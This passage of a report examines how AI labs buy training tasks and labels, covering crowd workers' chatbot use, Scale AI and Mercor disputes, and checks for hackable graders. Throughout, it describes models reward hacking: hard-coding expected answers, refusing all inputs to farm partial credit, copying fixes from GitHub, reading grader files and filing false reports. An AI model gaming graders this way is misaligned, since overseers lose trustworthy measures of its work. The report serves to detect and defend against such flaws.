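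Most of the mistakes were systematic, such as confusing two similar animals, and larger models learned them more readily than smaller ones. On the mislabeled images, larger models scored higher than smaller ones when Northcutt and colleagues used the original labels, but lower when they used the corrected ones. Some of the corrections were also wrong, even though all five workers had agreed on them.

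These collections are old, but hiring experts has not ended the problem, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

### When workers began to use chatbots

By mid-2023 a worker could hand many jobs to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a classifier to recognise summaries by ChatGPT and estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46% of the 46 summaries. The estimate is rough because the sample is so small, but the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

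*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment that tried to stop this. The researchers gave the same kind of job to 720 workers on Prolific, a platform designed for research. Without any restrictions, an estimated 27.6% of the summaries came from a language model. When the researchers asked workers not to use one and showed the abstract as an image, which prevented copying, the share fell to 15.9%.

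The suspected chatbot summaries kept more of the essential keywords, 40% against 31%, and keyword retention had closely matched human judgements of quality in earlier work. A buyer who scored each summary separately would therefore have preferred them. But they were also much more alike, a drawback that was visible only across the whole set.

Newer measurements of suspected language model use vary widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 participants about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. In the basic version of the survey, they suspected 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of Mechanical Turk participants of using a language model. All participants had approval ratings above 98% from earlier jobs, so the rating did not screen out those suspected. Xu and Malkin relied mainly on records of copying and pasting and had no proof in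 individual cases.

At the Mechanical Turk rate, three randomly chosen workers would include at least two chatbot users 93% of the time, compared with about 2% of the time at the Prolific rate. If the workers all consult the same chatbot, a majority vote on Mechanical Turk would mostly repeat that chatbot's mistakes.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk helped less than it seemed to. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants in that version may still have used a language model. Careless work was also common, with 29.4% giving poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Hidden test questions don't solve the problem of model use either, because a model can answer typical ones at least as well as a person.

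Many buyers probably don't notice when workers use chatbots. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that newcomers overlook some cases. Most of the 44 treated unusually fast work as a warning sign, but the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots were not faster. They took a median of ten minutes, against six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

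Researchers disagree about how serious the threat to surveys is. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an AI agent, built by the political scientist Sean Westwood, that answered surveys like a human and evaded detection. It also describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts, an older kind of fraud. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger from AI, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

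Labs have the same trouble with their own contractors. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* reported that several people hired to review ChatGPT prompts had lost their jobs for using AI tools. There are more than 10,000 of these contractors, and the agencies that manage them were auditing them for such shortcuts.

### Scale AI's quality record

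Scale AI sold labels to Google, OpenAI and other large customers, using contractors from platforms it owned, such as Remotasks and Outlier. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about Bulba Experts, a Scale program that was supposed to employ specialists to train Google's AI systems. According to Landymore's summary of the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and reasoning written by chatbots.

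A former manager who reviewed contractors' work told Inc. that customers asked for people with certain degrees but that nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said that Scale had once assigned 800 spammers to the team. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some whom Scale had caught came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were supposed to screen work with ZeroGPT, a program for detecting chatbot text. Such programs were unreliable at the time. GPTZero, a similar program, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries when Veselovsky and colleagues tried it in 2023.

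Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents describe what contractors submitted and the reply is about what Google received. Landymore gives no figure for how much spam reached Google.

According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale also kept lists that rated its contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and it had banned some by mistake. Such ratings help only if they are accurate, and a vendor that bans honest people loses workers it needs.

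Some of Scale's customers were dissatisfied, but it is hard to tell how much quality affected their decisions to leave. An engineer at Dexterity, which makes warehouse robots, told The Information that Scale's labels seemed almost AI-generated, yet Dexterity took a couple of years to switch suppliers. In June 2025, OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and said it needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). But the news came days after Meta, an OpenAI competitor, bought a large stake in Scale.

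Foody, whose company Mercor competes with Scale, said that Scale had lost its focus on quality. Briefly's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO* reports Scale's reply that its data quality metrics were at record highs. Sales don't settle the argument, because Forbes reports that Scale's revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to almost $1 billion in 2025 while the company was moving its investment from labeling to building AI applications for businesses and governments.

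Outlier now checks contractors' identities and monitors their screens. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria in October 2026. Scale rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Monitoring can reveal a borrowed account or an open chatbot window but, like Mercor's time-tracking software, it can't measure how carefully contractors work.

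### Why training tasks are harder to check than labels

Workers who label the same photo can vote on the right answer, but this check doesn't carry over to task writing. If three contractors each write a task about the online shop's discount bug, they deliver three different tasks, with no common answer to compare. In Foody's example, each task would also cost $1,500 in expert time.

A vendor can have three people review one grader, but it should not let the majority decide. A reviewer who finds a shortcut can prove it by running it, so one discovery outweighs any number of reviewers who found nothing. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding the shortcut and they search independently, the chance that at least one of the three finds it is 66%. If the vendor rejected the task only when at least two reviewers found the shortcut, it would catch it 22% of the time, less often than with a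 single reviewer.

Vendors can give reviewers hidden tests too, by planting a known shortcut in a task and seeing whether the reviewer finds it. But if a review takes four hours at $150 an hour, ten such tests cost $6,000 per reviewer, while ten test labels cost less than a dollar. The tests also cover only the kinds of shortcut the vendor already knows about.

Reviewers are also hard to rate when there are few reviews to judge them by. Even if a buyer knows the right answer to every item, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points with 2,000 labels but 9 points with 20 task reviews, which is too large to distinguish a good reviewer from an average one. The Dawid and Skene method needs even more data because it also has to estimate the right answers.

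A task writer's grader usually can't be checked against a known correct one. Unlike a label, which describes one photo, a grader has to score every attempt a model might make, and a correct reference solution is only one of those attempts.

The share of wrong labels in a dataset also stays the same after delivery, while a model can learn to seek out a grader's mistakes. Suppose 33 of 1,000 tasks are hackable, matching the 3.3% of labels that Northcutt and colleagues found to be wrong. The model has learned to cheat in half of its rollouts on these tasks, and it passes 5% of its rollouts on the other 967 by doing the work. With ten rollouts per task, it passes 165 times by cheating and about 484 times legitimately, so about a quarter of its passes come from cheating.

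### What a buyer of tasks can still use

Reviewers of the same kind tend to miss the same errors, so a vendor gains more from adding different kinds of reviewers than from adding more of the same kind. For example, a programmer could read the tests while several models from different developers try to cheat on the task. Three attempts by the same model are more likely to miss the same shortcut.

Letting software choose what people check also works for tasks. For ImageNet, getting five opinions on each of the 5,440 flagged labels took 27,200 judgements, compared with 250,000 for the whole collection. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used the same approach, starting with an automated filter. This saves more time when each check takes hours, but shortcuts that the software doesn't flag remain in the delivered tasks.

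A buyer should also compare the tasks in a delivery with one another, since the chatbot summaries looked good individually and their sameness was visible only when they were viewed as a group. A vendor that records who wrote each task can recheck a contractor's other tasks after finding one that a chatbot wrote. Both checks take little work compared with a full review of every grader.

The labeling trade also has useful management routines. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* recommends holding regular sessions to align reviewers' standards and recording how each reviewer's judgements drift over time. It also advises buyers to compare vendors by cost per accepted item, not by hourly rates or volume.

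For training tasks, choosing the vendor with the lowest cost per accepted task can be a mistake, because some accepted tasks are hackable. Suppose one vendor charges $1,000 for each task it delivers and the lab accepts 80% of them, while another charges $700 and the lab accepts 50%. The first costs $1,250 per accepted task and the second $1,400. But if 30% of the first vendor's accepted tasks are hackable and only 10% of the second's are, the first costs $1,786 per robust task and the second $1,556.

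## What can a lab check before and during training?

A lab can run cheap automatic checks on every task it buys, but it can afford to have experts study only some tasks. The table orders the main checks roughly by cost, assuming that an expert costs $150 an hour and a rollout costs between 10 cents and $1, as Redwood Research estimates.

| Check | Cost per task | Defects it finds | Defects it misses |
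|---|---|---|---|
| Run the reference solution | Cents | Missing files, crashes, tests that reject the vendor's own answer | Hackable graders, tests that reject other correct answers |
| Run empty and trivial attempts | Cents | Graders that reward doing nothing | Shortcuts specific to one task |
| Tell a model to cheat | From about 3 cents | Hackable graders | Impossible tasks, shortcuts this model can't find |
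| Run 64 trial rollouts | $6 to $64 | Tasks that the model always or never passes | Rare shortcuts, dishonest passes |
| Read ten trajectories | About $225 | Unearned passes, misleading software errors | Anything that didn't happen in those ten |
| Have a second expert solve the task blind | About $600 for four hours | Impossible tasks, missing information, some overly strict tests | Hackable graders |
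| Monitor training | Depends on volume | Shortcuts that the model learns along the way | Shortcuts that look like honest work |

### The reference solution and trivial attempts

A lab can first run the vendor's reference solution, which for the shop task is the human developer's repair. If it fails, the task may lack a file, its tests may be wrong, or the lab's own setup may be at fault. Rajan dropped one of 50 tasks from an audit because the human repair failed in the audit's test system. A single run can also miss faults that appear only intermittently. If a database fault makes a correct repair fail 10% of the time, one run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and ten runs have a 35% chance.

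Next, the lab submits attempts that should earn no reward, such as an empty answer or the same answer to every question. The vendor Centific does this by running a set of scripted agents on every task before any real model runs.

Graders that give partial credit are especially likely to fail this check. *Avalon-M1* describes a task to build a graphics driver. In the visible test cases for compiling shaders (small graphics programs), 93% expected an error. The three highest-scoring attempts scored 0.71 to 0.76, with about 80% of each score coming from refusing every shader, while the best honest driver scored 0.37. In another task, printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score.

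A grader can prevent this by correcting for chance. Youden's J, for example, adds the share of valid inputs that a program accepts to the share of invalid inputs that it rejects, then subtracts 1. A program that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A cryptography environment in the same training run multiplied the two shares instead, which still gives 0 for rejecting everything but gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for flipping a coin. A simulated guesser would have scored about eight times as much as the environment's partial reference solution.

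The lab can also corrupt the reference solution's output and check whether the grader rejects it. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks, making 780 wrong versions by scaling numbers, adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even after Rajan replaced the other results with "not a number". An AI agent given up to an hour per task to cheat finished four of these five tasks without managing to cheat on any, so corrupted outputs can reveal flaws that an attack misses.

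None of these checks would catch the hackable version of the shop task, because none of them tests a line written only for the order in the complaint.

### Trial rollouts and deliberate attacks

Trial rollouts show whether a task's pass rate falls within the range that buyers want, roughly 2% to 70%, but a pass rate in that range is weak evidence that the grader is sound. Rajan examined the public results of 134 models on 49 tasks. The average pass rate was 63.5% on the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack and 25.7% on the other 21. Most of the gap arose because the hackable tasks were passable at all, and a minimum pass rate also selects for passable tasks.

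Trials can miss a rare shortcut that training then makes common. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub of environments, found no shortcut rare enough to be safe. Results also depend on which model is used in the trial. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts that arose naturally in multi-step tasks, and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a trial that finds no cheating on easy tasks is weak evidence about hard ones.

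A lab can learn more by telling a model to cheat. Rajan paid $1.43, about 3 cents per task, to have Claude Sonnet 4 write up to three fake repairs for each of 50 tasks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes a larger search, with over 40,000 attempts on 1,860 command-line tasks. In 395 of the tasks, at least one attempt seemed to cheat, and 331 remained after more attempts, automatic classification and spot checks by people.

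An apparent exploit can be a correct solution. When Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for fake repairs without showing it the human repair, 31% of those that passed were the same as the human repair. A lab that didn't compare the two would blame the vendor for defects that don't exist.

Fixing a grader is harder than breaking it. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the human repair. In one version of this experiment, a model acting as judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were fixed, but running the tests showed that only one was.

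*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a safer procedure in which one model cheats, a second changes the grader to stop it, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. With Gemini 3 Flash in these roles, the procedure cut the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of successful cheating on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks from 39% to 17%.

Zeng and colleagues found that a single task often has several exploits, so a lab has to search again after each repair. *Avalon-M1* reports, for example, that after later commits were removed from the repositories in one collection, 24 of 66 attempts in the next audit downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub instead. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the others.

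### How many exploits do models find when asked?

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports experiments with planted flaws, so researchers can count the flaws a model misses. The nonprofit research group built about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own vulnerable grader. The easiest exploit only requires adding a particular comment to the code. In a harder one, the submitted code changes the inputs the grader uses to calculate the expected answers. In principle, a model can work out every exploit from hints in the problem descriptions.

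The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen fell below 5%. A lab that ran Qwen only on trials that didn't ask for exploits would have missed most of the flaws it could find when asked.

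Qwen models were also very slow to learn to cheat during reinforcement learning unless they were prompted to look for exploits. In one of those runs, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

The 35% figure doesn't transfer directly to purchased tasks. Both models are small by current standards, so a lab's best model would probably find more. But real flaws come without hints, which makes them harder to find.

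A lab can also use training to search for exploits. In a practice run, the lab prompts the model to look for shortcuts and announce each one it uses. Training makes the successful shortcuts common, and the lab finds them by searching for the announcements. It then repairs the graders and discards the practice model. This costs far more than running a few attacks on each task, but it can reveal shortcuts too rare to appear in a trial.

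### Open-source audit tools

Two free tools automate some of these checks for environments in the format that Prime Intellect's hub uses. With *rlenv_audit*, a coding agent runs six checks and scores the environment out of ten. The agent writes about 20 correct, wrong and oddly formatted answers, then compares the reward each one gets with its own judgement of the answer. It also checks that the environment loads and suits the buyer's stated purpose.

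Two other checks need a model that can produce rollouts, and the last one needs the buyer to name benchmarks that the tasks might overlap with. If either is missing, the tool leaves the checks that need it out of the average, so an environment can get a high mark even if no model has attempted its tasks.

hinanohart (2026), in *envfuzz*, takes a more hostile approach. Scripted attacks try to earn reward by doing no work, by satisfying the required format, by adding keywords or by repeating information that the environment leaks. The tool correctly classified all 12 of its test environments, seven hackable and five sound. But these were synthetic environments built for exactly these attacks, and the project's automated tests don't cover its use on real ones. It also doesn't handle browser environments or shortcuts that emerge during training. hinanohart calls it a "falsifier", because an exploit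 proves that an environment is hackable, while a clean result shows only that the listed attacks failed.

Neither tool is likely to find the gap in the shop task's tests. The attacks in *envfuzz* are generic, and 20 answers for a whole environment leave most of its 500 tasks unexamined.

### What people find, and how many tasks they should inspect

Trajectories show how a model got its score. The first question in Auriel W's checklist for reading them is whether the model earned the score or took a shortcut. Another is whether the reader could solve the task with the same information. If not, the environment needs fixing before anyone trains on it again. If several attempts fail at the same point, the model may lack a skill or the instructions may leave out a fact. A reader with little time should start with successful attempts by a model told to cheat, because ordinary attempts may not contain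 the shortcut.

A blind solve by a second expert can expose overly strict tests, because they may reject the expert's correct solution. But one solve will often miss the problem. If the tests reject 30% of correct repairs, a correct repair by the expert still has a 70% chance of passing. A blind solve can also show that the instruction and the reference solution disagree. Rajan found 15 attempts in the SWE-smith collection that followed the instruction more closely than the official repair did.

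To find hackable graders, an expert has to look for shortcuts. This takes four hours and costs $600 per task, so examining all 500 tasks in an order would cost $300,000, and the lab may inspect a sample instead. The sample has to be random because some subcontractors polish the first 5% of a delivery.

Suppose 10% of the tasks are hackable and the lab inspects 30. A perfect reviewer finds at least one flaw with probability

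1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

A reviewer who spots only 35% of flaws, the share that EleutherAI's models found, has a 0.1 × 0.35 = 3.5% chance of finding one in each task. The probability of finding at least one in the sample is then

1 − 0.965³⁰ ≈ 66%.

This reviewer would have to inspect 85 tasks to reach 95%, which raises the cost from $18,000 to $51,000. The reviewer's skill also determines how much the lab can conclude from a clean sample. If a perfect reviewer finds nothing in 30 tasks, the lab can be 95% confident that no more than 9.5% of the batch is hackable. With the weaker reviewer, the limit is 27%.

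The lab must also decide how many flaws to tolerate. The table compares a careful vendor, 2% of whose tasks are hackable, with a careless vendor, 10% of whose tasks are hackable.

| Rule for a sample of 30 | Vendor | Rejected by a perfect reviewer | Rejected by a reviewer who spots 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject at the first flaw | Careful | 45% | 19% |
| Reject at the first flaw | Careless | 96% | 66% |
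| Reject at the second flaw | Careful | 12% | 2% |
| Reject at the second flaw | Careless | 82% | 28% |

A perfect reviewer can separate the two vendors fairly well by rejecting a batch at the second flaw. The weaker reviewer can't separate them with either rule, because a third of the careless vendor's batches get through when the reviewer rejects at the first flaw, and almost three quarters get through when the reviewer waits for the second.

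Sampling is better for judging a vendor than for removing bad tasks from a delivery. If 50 of 500 tasks are hackable, a reviewer who misses nothing and inspects 30 tasks finds three of them on average. The other 47 remain unless the lab rejects the batch or searches the rest for similar flaws.

### Watching the training run

Training involves far more attempts than any trial, so it exposes flaws that earlier checks missed. The *Avalon-M1* team audited its 147 environments every one to three days during training, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. Software searched the records for crashes, attempts to read the grader's files and clusters of identical scores. The team also reconstructed the three best attempts in each environment to see what the model had done. It first found many kinds of flaw in these records rather than in code reviews. In 60 environments, the model could see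 some form of the reference answer, most often in feedback or error messages.

If a software failure crashes an environment and it returns a score of zero, the algorithm counts the zero against the model, so the lab should discard or repeat the attempt. Stricter checks also cause errors. The team had to repair 23 environments for problems such as blocking honest work or hiding results.

A language model can read many more trajectories than people can. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model judge was highly effective at recognising clear cases of reward hacking, and that extra hidden tests added little. Subtle cases are harder, and Rajan cites another study in which a model judge detected malicious code repairs with only 55.4% accuracy. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still cause harm, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated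 Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

Labs may not need to check every answer that a grader accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model replaced digits according to fixed rules, while the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, which the model could copy. Ordinary training raised the reward but lowered the share of correct answers. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and corrected the training accordingly, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers still gave 95.2%.

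This result is encouraging, but audits would probably work less well on purchased tasks. A program can check digit replacements exactly, and copying was common from the start, so even a partial audit would often find it. But an audit of a quarter of the passes could easily miss a shortcut that appears only a few times.

Once a monitor flags a rollout, the lab can penalise it or leave it out of training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares several interventions in two environments, including one where a small model could overwrite its own tests. The best interventions produced models about as capable as those trained without the loophole. A lab can therefore sometimes keep using a flawed task if its monitor detects the shortcut. Otherwise, the lab has to pull the task until someone repairs it.

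### Letting the model report a faulty task

The model attempts every task many times, so it may find a flaw before any person does. Ordinary training rewards the model more for exploiting the flaw than for reporting it. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a February 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes reversing this incentive by letting the model report a task as hackable. A verified report would receive more reward than solving the task, for example 1.1 points instead of 1.

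The obvious risk is that the model will file many false reports. After a rejected report, it would normally get the same task again without the option to report, so an occasional false report would not lower its reward. The incentive to report falsely is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose the model solves a task 3% of the time, the judges wrongly accept 5% of false reports, and an accepted report earns 1.1 points. Reporting first then raises its expected reward by 0.05 × (1.1 − 0.03), or about 0.05 points, which is more than the 0.03 it could expect from honest work alone.

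To prevent this, the proposal requires the model to explain the exploit and submit two nearly identical answers as evidence. Both answers should fail, but the one that uses the exploit passes. For the shop task, both answers would leave the discount bug in place, and one would add a line with the expected total for the order in the complaint. Several model judges would check the report, and a person would confirm it. If the demonstration fails, another model trained to cheat could try the exploit.

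The lab would also include some tasks that it believes are secure and penalise the model for reporting weaknesses in them. Other tasks would contain a known weakness, and the lab would severely penalise the model for exploiting it instead of reporting it. If the lab discovers a hack late, it could resume training from a version of the model saved before the hack, using corrected scores.

Another proposal from 2026 lets the model appeal if a task is impossible, ambiguous or wrongly graded. The model must provide evidence that a judge can check, such as proof that a file is missing, and state the probability that the appeal will succeed. The lab scores this probability with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this score is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a successful appeal and 0 for a rejected one.

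Suppose an appeal has a 20% chance of success. A model that outputs 20% loses 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 points on average. If it outputs 90%, it loses 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.65 points. The model therefore does best by outputting its real estimate, and the lab can prioritize the appeals with the highest probabilities.

A model could still avoid all losses by never appealing. To prevent this, the proposal would have the lab make the model state a probability at random points in tasks it hasn't appealed, and penalise it if the probability is high. The lab would also plant impossible tasks and penalise the model for staying silent about them. The random checks would have to continue because the model might learn to recognise planted tasks. Simple judges would settle easy appeals and pass difficult ones to stronger models and finally to people.

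This method rewards the model for predicting the judges' decisions, which may differ from the truth. If the judges keep accepting a certain kind of bad evidence, the model can learn to submit it with high confidence.

Both proposals are speculative, and the LessWrong post describes its proposal as untested. It also warns that rewarding reports could make models better at finding exploits. But if the lab passes an upheld report on to the vendor, the vendor would have what it needs to reproduce the flaw.

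## Why do labs tell vendors so little, and what does it cost?

A model's report of a faulty task can improve the task only if the lab passes the report on to the vendor. Vendors often don't even learn how a lab used their work, as one founder admitted to Barber and Denain.

How a lab uses a task affects which flaws matter. Labs use environments for reinforcement learning, benchmarks and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded solutions. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for reinforcement learning were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks, but a founder said that labs behind the leaders are more interested in fine-tuning. The hackable version of the online shop's discount task does little harm in fine-tuning, because the lab needs only one good solution and a person can read it before the model trains on it. In reinforcement learning,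 the same task can teach a model to hard-code answers. A vendor that doesn't know how the lab will use a task can't judge how many hours to spend looking for shortcuts.

Even a vendor that knows its tasks were used for reinforcement learning may not know which ones the model exploited, or how. The fix depends on the exploit. The vendor has to write more tests if the model hard-coded the total for the order in the complaint, but has to remove the later commits if the model copied the repair from them.

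A vendor can see whether the lab orders again, but that is only weak evidence of quality. Suppose a lab drops 20% of its vendors each year for unrelated reasons, such as a smaller budget, and then drops 20% of the remaining vendors with bad tasks because of those tasks. In total, it drops 20% of vendors with good tasks and 36% of those with bad ones. A vendor that initially thinks its tasks are 50% likely to be bad should raise that to 64% if the lab drops it, and lower it to 44% if the lab orders again.

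### What the labs are protecting

A lab's order shows which skills it wants its model to gain, and many vendors also work for the lab's rivals. Mercor serves the largest labs as well as the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, according to 茄子. Barber and Denain write that labs build tasks themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential.

This is a good reason to be careful with orders, but a weaker reason to keep quiet about defects, since the vendor already knows what it sold. The vendor also learns from a defect report that the lab examined the task and perhaps trained on it. A long series of reports could reveal more, such as which skills an unreleased model has recently gained.

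Labs have a much stronger case for withholding trajectories. A trajectory shows what an unreleased model can do and how it works through a problem. A rival could also train its own model on the trajectories, which is called distillation. At Mechanize's projected 500,000 tokens per attempt, 64 attempts at each of 500 tasks would produce 16 billion tokens. The worry is realistic. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* recounts Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese labs Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek distilled its models on a large scale.

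Publishing an exploit carries a different risk. Developers train new models on text from the web, so a model could learn a published exploit before it attempts the task, much as GPT-5.2 had learned from public release notes. A lab can filter such reports out of its own training data but not out of a rival's. This risk is a reason not to publish working exploits, but it hardly applies to a private message to the vendor that has to fix the grader.

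### When Meta bought into Scale AI

A lab also has to consider who might own the vendor later. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on Meta's models. Scale's other customers had been sending their data to a company that now belonged partly to a competitor.

Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025) carries the original Reuters report. Google had paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to pay about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news about Meta's stake in Scale, Google was talking to Scale's rivals about moving the work. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI was looking to leave. Five sources told Reuters that labs competing with Meta feared exposing their research priorities and plans. Customers often gave Scale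 proprietary data and prototype products to work on. Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data.

Some customers left Scale for reasons other than secrecy. Google had been trying for over a year to spread its orders among more suppliers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company had begun to wind down its work with Scale before the deal, and that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data. Scale's disputed quality record may also have played a part. But ownership best explains why Google suddenly wanted to move all its key contracts, since the quality of Scale's work had not changed that week.

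Competitors quickly advertised their independence. Jonathan Siddharth, the chief executive of Turing, called neutrality "essential", and the chief executive of Handshake said demand had tripled overnight. Both had an obvious interest in saying so, and a neutral vendor can lose its neutrality by selling a stake.

### The breach at Mercor

Less than a year later, labs had to worry about theft. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that Mercor used. Nolan's (2026) *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have the data. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the group claimed hundreds of gigabytes, while Kannegieter reports four terabytes, including source code and video interviews with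 experts.

Kannegieter reports that a copy of the stolen material was allegedly offered for $1 million, without exclusive rights. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so a buyer might have got months of expert work for less than Mercor spent on contractors in a day. But Kannegieter stresses that it was unclear how much of the material was training data or labs' methods and how much was personal information about the experts.

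*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a copy of WIRED's original report, reports that Meta stopped all its projects with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach, and that other major labs were reconsidering their work with Mercor. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating. Meta had still not resumed the work in late July, according to 茄子. Mercor kept growing anyway, and its valuation doubled to $20 billion by November.

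A lab's own security can't protect what it has sent to a vendor. If Mercor had held a file of exploits for each customer, with trajectories attached, the thieves might have taken that too.

### American vendors with Chinese customers

Labs got another reason for caution in November 2026, when the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine data companies, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, to work for Chinese labs. The evidence varied from company to company, according to EconoTimes' summary of the investigation, *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, but not all nine companies necessarily sold environments.

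Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. That figure is second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and it covers much more than training tasks.

By early December, Ali Ansari, who runs the competing vendor Micro1, and a founder of Scale AI had publicly attacked Mercor over the sales. Foody confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, and he rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping them copy American models (Куликова, 2026, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Sacra estimates Mercor's revenue at $3 billion a year, so 1% is $30 million, or 6% of the $500 million. If all these figures are right, most of the $500 million goes to other vendors.

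The share may grow, because Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers (Osawa, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the US government could stop such sales under existing law.

None of this shows that a vendor passed one lab's secrets to another. But vendors may adapt and resell environments, as ChinaTalk found, so an American lab that reports a flaw may be improving a product that its competitors also buy. An exclusive deal avoids this but costs four to five times as much.

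### What silence costs

Suppose a vendor sells 500 tasks a quarter to each of three labs, and a fault in its template makes 10% of them hackable, or 150 a quarter across the three labs. If one lab reports the fault after the first quarter and the vendor fixes it, the three labs receive 450 fewer hackable tasks over the rest of the year. At $480 of compute for one training run on each task, the report saves $216,000, but only $72,000 of this goes to the lab that sent it. The other $144,000 goes to its competitors. The reporting lab also takes all the risk of revealing something, so each lab may reasonably stay silent even though all three would be better off if one of them reported the fault.

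Vendors also find rejections hard to interpret when labs give few details. A lab that refuses 10% of an order of 500 tasks at $2,000 each saves $100,000. If it says only that the quality was too low, the vendor can't tell whether the tasks were faulty or the lab wanted a discount. Honest disagreement is possible too, as the conflicting audits of DeepSWE showed. A vendor that expects to lose payment for 10% of its tasks whatever it does will raise its price by about 11%, even for labs that reject fairly. Such a vendor has less reason to check its tasks, because better work won't reduce arbitrary rejections. If the lab described the exploit in enough detail to reproduce it, the vendor could settle most cases by running it.

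Labs in China blacklist suppliers, a much harsher penalty than refusing one batch, even though 硅星人 describes quality standards there as vague. A vendor blacklisted without an explanation may not know what to change before it approaches another customer.

Careful vendors also lose a record that other buyers could read. Suppose two vendors each deliver 500 tasks, of which 10 are hackable in the first order and 50 in the second. A buyer who inspects a sample of 30 tasks from each can't reliably tell them apart. If training exposes 35% of the flaws, though, the lab finds about three or four in the first order and 17 or 18 in the second. A buyer who saw those counts and used nine as the cutoff would misjudge either vendor only about 1% of the time. The lab already has the counts when training ends, but it doesn't share them, so the next buyer has to start again with a sample.

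The counts would need context, because a model that rarely cheats exposes fewer of the flaws in its tasks. A vendor could look careful only because it sold to a lab with such a model.

### Ways to tell vendors more

A lab has options between telling vendors nothing and handing over its training logs. These options differ in how much they reveal and how far anyone has tried them.

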